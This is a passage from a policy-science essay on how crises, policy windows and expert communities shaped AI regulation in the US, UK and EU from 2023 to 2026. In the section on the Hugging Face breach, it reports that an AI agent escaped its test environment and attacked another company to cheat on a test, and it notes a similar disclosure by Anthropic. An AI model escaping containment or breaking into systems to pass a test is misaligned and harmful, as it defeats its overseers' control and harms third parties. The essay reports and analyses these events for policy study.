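The worry spread to other officials and to Canada. Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House's National Economic Council, told Fox News that the matter was urgent, and Canada's central bank held a similar meeting with the country's large banks (Gökkoyun and Zengin Okay, 2026, *Bessent ve Powell, Anthropic'in yapay zeka modeli Mythos'un siber risklerini bankalarla görüştü*, Anadolu Agency). *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries* (Mueller, 2026) traces part of Bessent's concern to the systems that banks use to send money. Advanced models had made banks more afraid of an outage. Financial regulators are responsible for dealing with threats to payments, so they can do more about them than about a warning of human extinction.

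Members of Congress reacted in a more scattered way. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026) describes a roundtable called "Artificial Intelligence and American Power", which a subcommittee of the House Oversight Committee held on 16 April. Many members worried openly about Mythos. Eli Crane, a Republican from Arizona, asked the panel whether the AI race might mean "engineering our own destruction". Maxwell Frost, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, had no faith that Congress would set sensible limits in time. Others asked about chatbots handling government data, pornographic fakes, AI's energy use, and military systems that might refuse to kill on moral grounds. Eric Burlison, a Republican from Missouri, wanted to know how districts could attract AI companies. A roundtable produces no bill or vote, and the subject of this one was so broad that its organisers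 may have planned it before anyone had heard of Mythos.

In June President Trump signed an order asking developers to voluntarily let the government review frontier models before release. His administration also used export controls to hold back Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, then let some companies and agencies use Mythos in late June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said he had found the safeguards appropriate (Zimmermann, 2026, *US releases Anthropic's Mythos to companies after block*).

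These measures account for the part of the 2026 revival that came before the Hugging Face breach. They are also the clearest case in this history of an AI announcement changing what a government did, because this administration had preferred to leave AI companies alone. However, the Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the administration and the company were in court when Mythos came out. The dispute could have influenced the decision to block Anthropic's models, but it would not explain an order that applied to every frontier developer.

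#### The breach of Hugging Face

The breach comes closest to Birkland's definition. OpenAI's agent escaped from its test environment and attacked Hugging Face to cheat on the test. MeriTalk's *House Democrats Urge Johnson to Hold Hearings With AI CEOs* calls it the first known cyberattack by autonomous AI. It was a minor disaster, since staff detected and contained it and nobody was hurt. It mattered more as a sign that an agent that would break into another company to pass a test might do worse to reach a more important goal. The public and most of Congress learned who was responsible from the same disclosure, on 21 July.

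Groups mobilised much as Birkland would expect. FedScoop's *Public interest coalition urges Congress to investigate OpenAI, Hugging Face hack* reports that dozens of organisations and academics signed an open letter ten days after the disclosure. They included the consumer group Public Citizen and Climate Defenders, neither of which specialises in AI safety. Their involvement shows that the issue was expanding beyond its usual participants. The signatories blamed the breach on OpenAI's own design choices for the agent, the test and the safeguards.

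On 10 August, 19 House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to schedule hearings with the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, and Democrats also wrote to both companies asking for details of the incidents. A month later, Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an investigation, and Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies access to information about its models (AP, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach*, 2026). At a House hearing on 15 September, members of both parties raised worries about AI with the Treasury secretary (Williams, *Amid protesters and a midterm, AI dominates Bessent hearing*, 2026).

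The White House meanwhile worked on the review framework that its June order had called for, and in August it outlined the framework to a few companies. *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that the White House still had not published the text in early October and that Democrats were pressing for it. The breach may have sped up this work, which had begun because of Mythos.

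Unlike the oil companies in 1989, OpenAI published a detailed report on the breach, called the incident a warning about increasingly capable AI, and by September was lobbying Congress for mandatory national safety rules. It may have done this out of real concern, but it may also have wanted to replace many state laws with one federal law that it had helped to write.

### Whether a crisis will bring regulation

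Many people who work on AI policy expect governments to regulate severe risk only after a crisis. Warnings about the future get less attention than problems voters already have. A crisis produces victims, pictures and somebody to blame. This makes it harder for the industry to confine the subject to specialists, and it puts politicians under pressure to show that they have acted. The Oil Pollution Act and the changes in aviation security after the attacks of 11 September 2001 fit this account. For AI, the earliest evidence came from Pete Waterman, who directs the federal programme that checks the security of cloud services. In the week of OpenAI's disclosure, he told an audience that they had long known such an attack was coming, "but it wasn't quite real. Now it is."

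Many shocking events change very little, however. School shootings in the United States are sudden, terrible and known to everyone within hours. Birkland describes how people blamed them on guns, video games, careless parents and underfunded schools. Congress increased penalties and paid for school security, both of which were easily within its power. After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the industry argued that the backup systems had worked. This was plausible because nobody had died and there was no visible damage. An AI company could make the same argument about an agent that its own staff caught.

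Baumgartner and Jones found that the American nuclear industry's political support had collapsed by 1974, five years before the accident at Three Mile Island. In hindsight, many people believe the accident ended the construction of nuclear plants there. Attributing government attention to AI risk in 2026 to the Hugging Face breach alone would be a similar mistake.

A size threshold does not solve the problem. Bracy reports that Simon MacDougall, a privacy and AI strategist, said the biggest event is not always the one that produces new rules, and that timing, public pressure, media reaction and the combination of several shocks also matter. DeLeo and colleagues cite similar findings from research on floods, where policy tended to change after repeated experience rather than single events. This partly answers the objection from school shootings and Three Mile Island, because an incident that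 seems to change nothing may still make officials readier to respond to the next one. But the answer needs a limit, or any failure to act could count as preparation for some later success. School shootings have recurred for decades and have produced only modest federal laws.

Attention can also lapse when no proposal is ready. After the 2001 attacks, Congress quickly passed the USA Patriot Act, most of which conservatives had wanted for years. The commission that investigated the attacks began work more than a year after they happened and reported in 2004. The law reflected existing proposals more than what had gone wrong at the airports.

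By this standard, AI policy had plenty of proposals ready in July 2026, and people responded to the same breach with different remedies. Lieu wanted a way to shut systems down. Representative Jay Obernolte wanted more resources for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests models. Representative Lori Trahan wanted Congress to pass the FRONTIER Act, an AI oversight bill she had written with Obernolte. By September, Senator Bernie Sanders was proposing to ban superintelligence. Birkland now thinks this is normal. He once assumed that an event brings the causes of a problem into focus, but he now believes that a large event becomes a symbol to which each group attaches its own meaning. Having a proposal ready is necessary if time is short, but when there are many, their supporters have to settle on one before the alarm passes. Congress had not settled on one by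 early October.

It is also uncertain which event members of Congress were responding to. In early September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that the race between AI companies could end in human extinction. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) cites people close to the negotiations over a bipartisan Senate safety bill, who said the resignation was the bill's main motive. *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) notes that Hawley investigated the breach and also used recent warnings about existential risk to support his case. A resignation harms no one and would not meet Birkland's conditions. Coxon's might have attracted much less notice if an AI agent had not already broken into a company that summer, but this is speculation.

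### Evidence fixed in advance

The most damaging objection is that people call an event "focusing" only after it has focused attention. If so, the claim that focusing events raise issues on the agenda is true by definition. Birkland concedes that his theory is "entirely retrodictive", meaning it explains the past but doesn't predict. But he also separates potential from actual focusing events, which begins to answer the objection because the five conditions can be scored without looking at what happened next.

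A fair test for AI would begin with a list of incidents, each scored within a week of happening. The list would have to include incidents that few people remember, since famous cases are only the ones that attracted attention. Anthropic's disclosure of 30 July would be useful to include because it resembled OpenAI's and involved three victims instead of one, but came second. If rarity matters as much as Birkland supposed, it should have drawn less new attention than OpenAI's did.

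Researchers would then need a measure of official attention to severe risk that is narrower than mentions of AI. They could count the speeches in the Congressional Record each quarter that discuss loss of control or mass harm, and compare that count with the number of speeches on other AI topics. If speeches on severe risk doubled in the two quarters after July 2026 while the others rose by a tenth, general interest in AI could not explain the difference. If both rose together, the election or the steady improvement of the models would explain the rise at least as well as the breach. The August recess and the November election fall within those two quarters, so it would help to compare them with the same months of earlier election years.

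Birkland looked for effects within two years of an event, a period that ends in July 2028 for the Hugging Face breach. If there is a binding federal rule on the testing or containment of frontier models by then, and its sponsors justified it by the incidents of 2026, that would support the view that a crisis brings regulation. If there is no such rule and speeches about loss of control have fallen back to their level of early 2026, the breach will be one of the many serious events that changed little.

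The claim about prepared proposals allows a cleaner test because the proposals are already public. A researcher could save the texts of the pending bills now and compare them with what Congress does after the next serious incident. If Congress passes a law within months and takes most of its wording from one of those bills, the incident will have worked as the Patriot Act example suggests. If Congress writes something new, preparation will have mattered less than Birkland's cases imply. If it again passes nothing, a shortage of proposals cannot be the obstacle.

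## Multiple streams and the policy window of 2023

By the end of 2023 the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union had responded differently to ChatGPT and the alarm that followed it. Britain held an international summit and founded an institute to test AI models. President Biden signed an executive order, and the Senate held forums but passed no major AI law. EU negotiators agreed on a law that the European Commission had proposed in 2021. Shared alarm can't explain these differences, but Kingdon's multiple streams framework might, because it also covers the proposals and political conditions that were already in place when the alarm began.

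### How the model works

Kingdon built on the "garbage can" model of organisations, which Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen published in 1972. They rejected the idea that decisions pass through orderly stages. In their account, which Signé summarises, an organisation has choices to make before it has matched them to problems, solutions before it has found issues they might answer, and decision makers who are looking for work.

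In the American debate of 2023, the Department of Energy's supercomputing expertise was a solution in search of a problem, and the excitement about AI gave it a new use. APS News' *Congress Scrambles to Steer AI Development* (2023) reports that the department's roughly $2 billion programme to deploy a new generation of supercomputers was about to end. That summer the department proposed a large AI initiative that would draw on this expertise. Rick Stevens, one of the proposal's lead authors, told a departmental advisory committee that it was designed as a follow-on to the supercomputer programme.

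Herweg, Zahariadis and Zohlnhöfer (2022), in *Travelling Far and Wide*, set out the assumptions behind Kingdon's model. Policymakers face ambiguity and have almost no time for any one issue. Most don't know at the start which policy they prefer, although they may be sure they want to stay in office. People with proposals can influence them as they form their preferences. The participants keep changing, and none understands the whole process.

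Three streams of activity run through this disorder. In the problem stream, people try to get conditions recognised as problems, using indicators, focusing events and feedback from existing programmes. Herweg and colleagues call someone who does this a problem broker, a term from the political scientist Åsa Knaggård. A problem broker does not need to have a remedy.

In the policy stream, specialists in and around government propose, criticise and combine ideas, a process Kingdon called softening up. Most ideas fail, but a proposal has a better chance if it is technically feasible and affordable, fits the specialists' values, and looks likely to win a majority. A proposal to license every large AI model, for example, would need a workable definition of "large", money for inspectors, and specialists who accept that the state should decide who may build software.

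The politics stream contains the government, the legislature, parties, interest groups and the national mood, which is public opinion as politicians perceive it. *Alive and Kicking at 40*, a review of research on the framework by Zohlnhöfer and Herweg, says that parties matter more in parliamentary systems than in the United States.

A policy window can open in the problem stream, when an indicator worsens sharply or a crisis occurs, or in the politics stream, when a government changes or the mood shifts. A new proposal does not open one. While the window is open, a policy entrepreneur tries to couple the streams. Hemesath (2025), in *The Role of Uncertainty in the Policy Process*, distinguishes two ways to do this. The entrepreneur can attach a finished proposal to a problem that worries policymakers, or use a political moment, such as a change of government, to promote a favourite proposal.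 For example, an advocate of licensing could present it as the remedy after a cyberattack, or as a natural part of the winner's programme after an election.

Successful coupling puts a proposal on the decision agenda, where Kingdon's original account stopped. Later researchers added a second coupling, in which an elected leader gathers the votes to adopt the proposal through concessions, package deals and sometimes manipulation. This addition matters for AI because many proposals reached a senator without being adopted.

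The streams also run at different speeds. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) note that attention shifts quickly while softening up is slow, and that most windows close before anyone can use them. A government that becomes alarmed before its specialists have finished developing proposals will have to use whatever is available.

### What officials thought about AI before ChatGPT

Schiff (2023), in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, examined 63 documents that the US federal government had listed on its AI website as key to its strategy, all published between January 2016 and December 2020. They included strategies, technical reports, budgets and statements of principle, mostly from the executive branch, and came to about 2,300 pages. Schiff read them paragraph by paragraph and labelled each relevant passage by the problems, solutions, events and indicators it mentioned. He also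 calculated each label's share within each document so that a few very long reports would not dominate the results.

He then sorted most of the labels into "traditional" ones, which concerned growth, technical progress, skills and competition between states, and "transformative" ones, which concerned social and ethical aims. He called mixed cases, such as safety and privacy, hybrid.

| Evidence that AI needed attention | Traditional | Transformative |
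|---|---|---|
| Documents that mention at least one focusing event | 40 | 10 |
| Share of all focusing events mentioned | 96% | 4% |
| Documents that mention at least one indicator | 31 | 13 |
| Share of all indicators mentioned | 84% | 16% |

Schiff used "focusing event" more loosely than Birkland, and included technical advances and AI's performance in games. Even so, officials hardly mentioned widely reported failures, such as wrongful arrests after faulty face recognition, or warnings from well-known figures such as Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. They wrote little about either social harms or catastrophe. The 96% does not mean that they ignored the first while worrying about the second, because Schiff had put expert concern in the traditional group.

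The most common "problem" in the documents was the need to realise AI's benefits. The other leading problems were security, the workforce and the performance of AI systems, and the top four made up 44% of all mentions. Fairness, inequality, human rights, vulnerable groups and value alignment (the fit between an AI system's behaviour and human values) together made up about 16%. Severe AI risk had no label of its own. A passage about loss of control might have gone under safety or value alignment, and one about engineered pathogens under misuse, so the figures don't measure exactly how rare the subject was.

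The favoured solutions matched these problems. Cooperation (mostly between government and industry), research and adoption, access to data, and training made up 53% of the solutions mentioned. Risk assessments, technical standards and reporting came next. Ethics appeared in 57 of the 63 documents, often in the introduction, but it was the dominant theme in only 12, compared with 40 for innovation. Officials often valued public trust because distrust might slow the spread of AI.

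Schiff suggested that many ethical proposals had failed Kingdon's tests. Calls to reduce inequality or regulate AI strictly went beyond what American policymakers found acceptable, while privacy did better because it seemed to have technical fixes. In 2019 the federal standards agency NIST reported wide agreement that AI standards should reflect ethical considerations, but said it was "not clear how that should be done". Agencies may also have kept to familiar tasks. The highway safety agency, for example, could work on the safety of driverless cars but had no obvious way to deal with inequality.

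These explanations are plausible, but counting mentions can't confirm them. Schiff did all the coding himself, so nobody measured whether a second reader would have agreed. His documents also leave out lobbying and most of what happened in Congress. The documents are still good evidence of the ideas federal agencies had worked on before the alarm of 2023, including plans to accelerate AI and some early tools for checking it.

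Interviews from the same period explain why catastrophic risk was hard to raise with governments. In late 2019 and 2020, Nathan and Hyams interviewed 16 people who worked on AI or biotechnology policy in governments, international bodies, companies and civil society (*Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, 2021). Many thought that governments would act only after a disaster. One person who wrote AI policy did not know what the response would be to a big international crisis involving AI. Another compared lawmakers to "single parents with three jobs", and others described officials who answered to the news cycle and to annual budgets.

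Vocabulary was also an obstacle. One interviewee said that talk of global catastrophic risk scared senior leaders and struck them as "too far out", and thought "tail end risk mitigation" might fit their existing concepts better. Another hoped that in three to five years someone could tell a senior general that they worked on existential risk without sounding like a "doomsday prepper". That meant between about 2022 and 2025, which turned out to be about right. The sample was small, and Nathan and Hyams found many of the participants through personal contacts, so the interviews cannot show how common these views were.

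### Britain from the white paper to Bletchley

On 29 March 2023 the British government published a white paper, a formal statement of policy, titled *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. The government asked existing regulators to apply five principles in their own fields: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and the ability to contest decisions. It proposed no new AI regulator and no immediate legislation. It had been working on this approach since before ChatGPT was released. Like the approach American agencies had preferred, it aimed at adoption and treated trust as a means to it.

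The problem stream changed within weeks. In late March 2023 the government's main worry was that regulation might discourage investment. On 24 May Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the official account listed existential threats among the risks discussed. In *Generative AI, generating crisis*, Cheung (2025) used methods of policy analysis that emphasise ideas to study this period. Cheung found that the release of prominent generative models had spread fears of "existential threats", and that the government changed its approach in response to a perceived crisis and a framing of AI as a threat to humanity. The change did not follow an actual disaster in Britain, such as a hospital closure or a bank failure.

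The policy stream offered fewer solutions. In April the government had announced £100 million for a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products like ChatGPT. Ministers presented it mainly as a way to build British capability and encourage the use of safe AI. By September it had become the Frontier AI Taskforce and was recruiting researchers to evaluate dangerous capabilities, and in November it became the AI Safety Institute. The taskforce and its budget predated the extinction statement of 30 May, and the government gave them a new purpose, much as one would expect from the garbage-can model.

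Politics allowed all of this to happen quickly. Sunak's party had a majority in the House of Commons, and neither a summit nor an institute of this kind needed an act of Parliament. He announced the summit on 7 June during a visit to Washington. Leading an international effort probably also appealed to a government looking for a role outside the EU. No change of government opened the window, since Sunak had been prime minister since October 2022, and the public had not demanded action.

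The summit met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The EU and twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Some governments and companies also agreed to work together on testing new models before release. Ulnicane's *Governance fix* counts the summit among the first international initiatives devoted to generative AI, along with reports by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and a process the G7 began in Hiroshima.

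The choice of problem limited which solutions were considered. *Frontier AI, power, and the public interest*, published by the European University Institute, criticizes the summit for devoting much of its attention to unforeseen capabilities and testing before release, at the expense of the question of who controls the technology. Testing easily met Kingdon's criterion of feasibility, since companies already did it and governments could pay scientists to join in. Breaking up the largest firms would have failed that criterion and probably the criterion of acceptable values too.

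*Regulating Generative AI Threats and Social Commons in the Public Interest* (Cheung, 2024), an essay published before the study, makes the related criticism that the government had created a body to ensure AI safety in the public interest, though it is hard to say who "the public" is or what its interests are. The essay points to more ordinary harms, such as a German publisher's plan to replace editorial staff and the fears that led Hollywood writers to strike. People who wanted action on extinction risk could answer that other institutions already dealt with employment and copyright, while almost nobody was testing models for dangerous capabilities. Both points can be right, but they don't settle how a government should divide its attention.

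Cheung's finding of a shift in British policy holds for the problem the government treated as central and for the new institute it created, but the government still imposed no binding duty on the developers of frontier models. Sunak announced the institute in a speech on 26 October, in which he also said that Britain would not rush to regulate. The King's Speech of 7 November, which set out the government's legislation for the coming session, contained no general AI bill. The white paper's system of principles and existing regulators remained in place.

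### The United States: an order and nine forums

American officials had more proposals to choose from than British officials did, but far more people could block those proposals. The problem stream developed much as it did in Britain. The White House met the heads of AI companies on 4 May, and on 16 May Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that the government should consider licensing the most capable models.

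In June Senator Schumer presented his "SAFE Innovation Framework". According to APS News, it had four goals: protecting national security, making people accountable for misuse, keeping AI consistent with democratic values, and ensuring that systems can explain how they reach conclusions. Almost nobody objected to these aims for future legislation, partly because they did not specify what any company would have to do. Schumer planned to work out the details at a series of Insight Forums, where he said experts and interested parties would do "years of work in a matter of months".

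In Kingdon's terms, Schumer wanted to finish the softening up of proposals before attention moved on. The Senate held nine closed forums between 13 September and 6 December, on subjects including innovation, work, elections, privacy, copyright and national security. One of the last two dealt with catastrophic risk. Covering so many subjects may have helped keep both parties and many interest groups involved, but senators spent only a small part of the autumn on catastrophic risk, which had done much to make AI an urgent issue.

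Congress did have worked-out bills, but mostly for other problems. In July, Senators Martin Heinrich and Mike Rounds introduced a bill to create a National AI Research Resource, which would have given researchers access to data and computing power but done little to prevent loss of control. According to APS News, the bill followed the recommendations of a task force that Congress had ordered, and Representative Jay Obernolte was sponsoring the House version. Research and access to data were among the most common solutions in the documents that Schiff studied, so this was a proposal from the earlier period, introduced at a better time.

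The politics stream was unfavourable. Democrats controlled the Senate and Republicans the House, and by August Speaker Kevin McCarthy had announced nothing comparable to Schumer's plan. In October the House removed McCarthy and had no elected speaker for three weeks, so even a finished AI bill would have had trouble passing that month. Schumer's group published its conclusions in May 2024 as a "roadmap" of recommendations to committees.

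Biden could act without Congress. His order of 30 October used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Companies had to tell the government when they were training a model that used more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and had to share the results of their safety tests. Earlier proposals had been held back because nobody agreed on how to measure whether a model was dangerous. The threshold avoided this problem because a company can estimate in advance how much computing a training run will take. Computing power is a crude proxy for danger, and it gets worse as developers learn to build more capable models with less computing. But the threshold was feasible to administer in 2023, as Kingdon's test requires.

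Much of the rest of the order came from work already under way. NIST had published a framework for managing AI risks in January 2023, and the order directed it to produce a companion for generative AI. The White House had published a *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* in October 2022, and the order included measures on discrimination and civil rights. Leading companies had promised in July 2023 to test their models before release. The order also directed the National Science Foundation to start a pilot of the research resource that Heinrich and Rounds wanted. Staff across the government could therefore attach many existing projects to one alarming problem, which helps explain how Biden signed such a long and varied document less than a year after the release of ChatGPT.

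Outside the multiple streams literature, Chatham House, a British policy institute, lists four conditions that affect whether crises lead to effective governance: how people frame the incident, how concentrated and legitimate authority is, whether established routes for coordination exist, and whether the main participants' incentives align. The contrast between the order and the forums supports the points about authority and incentives. Sunak and Biden each had enough authority for the measures they chose, while Schumer needed agreement from people whose incentives differed from his. However, concentrated authority also makes measures easier to reverse, because a new president can revoke what a predecessor adopted alone.

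### The European Union, where a proposal already existed

The European Commission had proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The draft banned a few uses of AI, imposed duties on high-risk ones such as the screening of job applicants, and left most others largely unregulated. Its rules depended on a system's purpose, which made them awkward to apply to a model that can write poetry, review contracts and explain chemistry.

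Member states had noticed this difficulty before the public did. Their governments adopted a common position on 6 December 2022, six days after the release of ChatGPT, and the text already contained rules for general-purpose systems. Such rules take longer than six days to draft and negotiate, so ChatGPT cannot have put general-purpose AI on the EU's agenda, although it made the subject much more prominent.

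In a book that adapts Kingdon's model to the EU, Herweg distinguishes agenda coupling, which gets a proposal onto the agenda, from decision coupling, which gets it adopted. The EU had completed agenda coupling on AI in 2021 and was preparing for decision coupling when ChatGPT appeared. ChatGPT came too late to affect whether there would be a proposal, but it could still change the proposal's contents and the terms of the bargain.

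The European Parliament's June 2023 version of the AI Act added duties for developers of foundation models. In September, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen quoted the statement on extinction risk in her annual address. In November, however, France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct instead of binding rules on foundation models, partly to protect European developers. This late disagreement put the whole law in some danger. In December, negotiators reached a compromise that required all developers of general-purpose models to meet some basic duties, and those whose models posed "systemic risk" to evaluate them and reduce the dangers. The law presumes such risk for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.

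The EU was therefore the only one of the three to agree on a binding statute that covered severe risk. Because a proposal already existed, people alarmed about AI could add to it and skip the slow early work of lawmaking. It also limited what they could ask for, since they were adding a chapter to a product-safety law whose basic design was two years old. Supporters of a ban or a licensing system had little chance to start over with a different design.

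A proposal under negotiation also gives opponents a chance to weaken or block it. Companies that disliked binding rules had little to oppose in London, because the government had not proposed any. In Brussels, they could use the argument about foundation models to try to weaken a text that governments had already accepted in outline. Greater attention therefore made the law more ambitious in one respect but also less certain to pass.

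These three cases suggest that the same shock leads to amendments where a bill is close to adoption, and otherwise to whatever action the executive can take alone. Three cases can't establish a rule, especially when the institutions differ so much. The EU might have responded to the shock with a binding law even without a draft waiting, since it mainly passes regulations.

### Whether the model predicts anything

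Critics often say that researchers treat Kingdon's metaphor as a theory. Once a policy has changed, one can always find a problem, a proposal, a favourable politician and a moment when they came together. Zohlnhöfer and Herweg cite reviews that found 645 English-language articles applying the framework between 2000 and 2022. A framework that fits so many cases may not rule out much. Cairney (2017), in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, argues that most scholars apply it superficially, without explaining the metaphor or connecting its concepts to their results.

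Zohlnhöfer and Herweg reply that the framework now has a testable core. Agenda change becomes more likely if a window opens, the streams are ready for coupling, and a policy entrepreneur promotes the change. Researchers have also proposed ways to measure each part. They concede that careless authors can still tell stories, but say there is no longer an excuse for doing so.

The British case is a hard test of this hypothesis. Neither a change of government nor a clear swing in public mood opened a window in the politics stream in 2023. Herweg and colleagues expect a government to act when a problem threatens its re-election, but few voters were going to choose a party because of its policy on extinction risk. A window could still have opened in the problem stream, but no indicator had crossed a recognised threshold and ChatGPT had done little visible harm. An analyst who scored these conditions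 in February 2023 would probably have predicted little government attention to AI risk that year. The framework can accommodate what happened only by giving great weight to problem brokers, who persuaded ministers that a crisis existed. Cheung's account supports that reading, but the outcome then depends on skill and timing, which are hard to score in advance.

The framework does better at explaining the form that policy took. In a paper last revised in October 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, Schiff wrote that the window for American AI policy had not closed, and that policy entrepreneurs who could turn social and ethical concerns into concrete solutions might find a willing audience. The measures that advanced in 2023 were mostly concrete: tests, reports, standards and a computing threshold. General demands to slow AI development or redistribute its benefits did not advance. The forecast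 deserves only modest credit because it was cautious and had no date. Still, it could have been wrong, since Congress could have responded to the alarm with a kind of sweeping law that nobody had drafted.

Researchers could test this better by rating proposals before anyone knows which ones governments will take up. When the next shock occurs, they could list the proposals in circulation and have several people rate each one for feasibility, cost and fit with prevailing values. If highly rated proposals advance no more often than the others, the survival tests do not explain which proposals advance.

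### Whether the streams were separate

Kingdon's model assumes that developments in one stream do not affect the others. In 2023 the same few companies were active in all three. OpenAI's product started the alarm. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed the statement on extinction risk, which helped to define the problem. Altman suggested licensing, and the companies' voluntary promises on testing preceded similar parts of Biden's order. The same executives met Sunak and senior American officials, and their firms lobbied in Brussels. If one group supplies the problem, the remedy and much of the political support, "coupling" starts to look like that group getting the policies it wants.

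Herweg and colleagues accept that researchers have questioned the independence of the streams in democracies too. They treat independence as a conceptual device, so the streams need only flow as if they were separate. This is a fair defence of the model as a way to organise research, but a weaker one of the model as an explanation. If a company shapes the problem to fit its own remedy, the timing of the match is no longer partly luck, and an analyst who assumes separate streams will miss the most important cause.

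Mukherjee and Howlett (2015), in *Who Is a Stream*, ask which people make up each stream. They match communities of experts to problems, groups that favour particular policy instruments to solutions, and coalitions of advocates to politics. On that view, the streams are separate to the extent that different people work in them, which researchers can check using lists of signatories, witnesses and meeting guests. For AI in 2023, the lists would overlap heavily among the most prominent figures and much less among the civil servants who wrote the drafts.

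The origins of the proposals also help to test this objection. The AI Act, NIST's framework and the research resource all began in public institutions before ChatGPT, for reasons that had little to do with fears of extinction. Altman's licensing idea did not become law in any of the three places, although he had as much access to politicians as anyone in the industry. The objection is much stronger for testing before release. The companies that would undergo the tests had already developed many of the methods, promised in July to use them, and attended the Bletchley summit in November, where governments endorsed the approach. For that policy, the evidence suggests one continuous effort by companies, researchers and officials, so Kingdon's separate streams describe it poorly.

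## Epistemic communities and the extinction statement

In 2023 several leaders relied on researchers and company heads who had signed public warnings about AI. Peter Haas's theory of epistemic communities explains how experts gain this kind of influence, but it applies only to groups that meet certain conditions.

### How experts gain influence

An epistemic community is a network of professionals with recognised expertise and an authoritative claim to knowledge that matters for policy. *Introduction* (Haas, 1992), which opens a special issue of *International Organization*, lists four things its members share: values that give them a reason to act, causal beliefs about what produces a problem and how a policy would change it, their own criteria for weighing evidence, and a policy aim, presumably because they think it would make people better off.

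Doctors who campaign against smoking would qualify as an epistemic community if they agreed that saving lives justifies restricting a legal trade, that tobacco causes cancer, that long-term studies of patients can establish this, and that governments should tax cigarettes and ban their advertising. Members can come from several disciplines and need not be natural scientists.

Haas's mechanism begins with uncertainty. Officials often fail to notice how little they understand until a crisis upsets their routines, although a scientific report that reaches the news can also alert them. A shock can also leave politicians unsure which policy would serve their own interests, so they turn to specialists. The specialists explain what causes the problem, who would gain or lose from a policy, and how the issue connects to others. They may also rule out some options as unworkable. Some specialists then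 take posts in ministries or international bodies, where their view of the problem can persist after the original alarm has passed.

Officials may also consult experts for less respectable reasons, such as to get support for a decision they have already made, someone to share the blame if it fails, or figures that justify waiting. Haas thought experts recruited for these reasons could still steer policy in a direction the officials had not intended. He did not assume the experts would be right, since members of a community can agree on a mistake.

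### Interest groups, movements and coalitions

Haas used the four features to separate epistemic communities from other groups that try to influence policy.

| Group | Values | Causal beliefs | Knowledge base | Policy interests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic community | Shared | Shared | Agreed | Shared |
| Interest group or social movement | Shared | Not shared | Disputed or absent | Shared |
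| Discipline or profession | Not shared | Shared | Agreed | Not shared |
| Legislators and government agencies | Not shared | Not shared | Disputed or absent | Not shared |

Haas classed economists as a whole as a profession, but the followers of one school, such as Keynesians, could be an epistemic community. Among the groups involved in disputes over whaling, he distinguished the scientists who studied whales from the industry's managers and the environmentalists who lobbied against whaling.

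A practical way to tell the groups apart is by how they respond to unwelcome evidence. Haas expected members of an epistemic community to withdraw from the policy debate if new findings undermined their causal beliefs, whereas an interest group would carry on. A trade association for AI companies, for example, would probably keep lobbying even if a study found the companies' products riskier than expected.

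Unlike a group of experts, a social movement also needs ordinary supporters. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* criticises a technical community for warning of existential risk before it had built a broad coalition that could turn public anxiety into political action. This criticism makes sense only if the experts and the movement are distinct.

The political scientist Paul Sabatier's concept of an advocacy coalition is broader still. It includes politicians, officials, campaigners, journalists and researchers who hold similar policy beliefs and cooperate over many years, usually against a rival coalition. An epistemic community can join one, but must then bargain with allies who may care little about its standards of evidence.

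Writers often ignore these distinctions. Dunlop (2011), in *Epistemic Communities*, found 638 works in 54 disciplines that cited Haas's essay, but few that identified a community by its four kinds of shared belief. Most used the term for any group of experts who advise on policy. Kalish (2025), in *Existential Risk*, and a few others have applied the concept to AI safety, which raises the question of whether AI safety researchers meet Haas's definition or only the looser one.

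### The ozone layer as the standard case

Haas's own case was the protection of the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet radiation. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, were destroying ozone in the stratosphere. Their models remained uncertain for years. According to *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992), at least 192 chemical reactions and 48 photochemical processes occur in the stratosphere, but most models included about 150 or fewer of them. Projected effects on public health were 90% higher if CFC emissions grew by 2.5% a year rather than 1.2%.

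In 1985 Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey published measurements of large ozone losses over Antarctica. Governments agreed in 1987 to limit CFCs under the Montreal Protocol, and 93 countries agreed in 1990 to ban them.

The community had members inside government. UCLouvain's *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer* lists Molina and Rowland alongside Robert Watson of NASA and Richard Benedick of the State Department, who led the American negotiators. Members persuaded officials and gained control of some channels through which governments made decisions. Most importantly, in Haas's account, they influenced the United States and DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, which changed the situation for every other government and company.

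*The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner 2005) gives companies a larger role. Leading chemical firms helped to shape governments' negotiating positions, first opposing a binding agreement and later supporting one, and then raced to sell substitutes. The two accounts overlap, since scientists may have changed the firms' minds, but Falkner's suggests that expert agreement might have achieved much less if producers had seen no market for substitutes.

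Severe AI risk is a harder case on both counts. Unlike the ozone loss that Farman measured, a loss of control over AI hasn't happened, so researchers cannot measure it. A company that gave up frontier AI would also have no equivalent product to sell.

### The pause letter and the extinction statement

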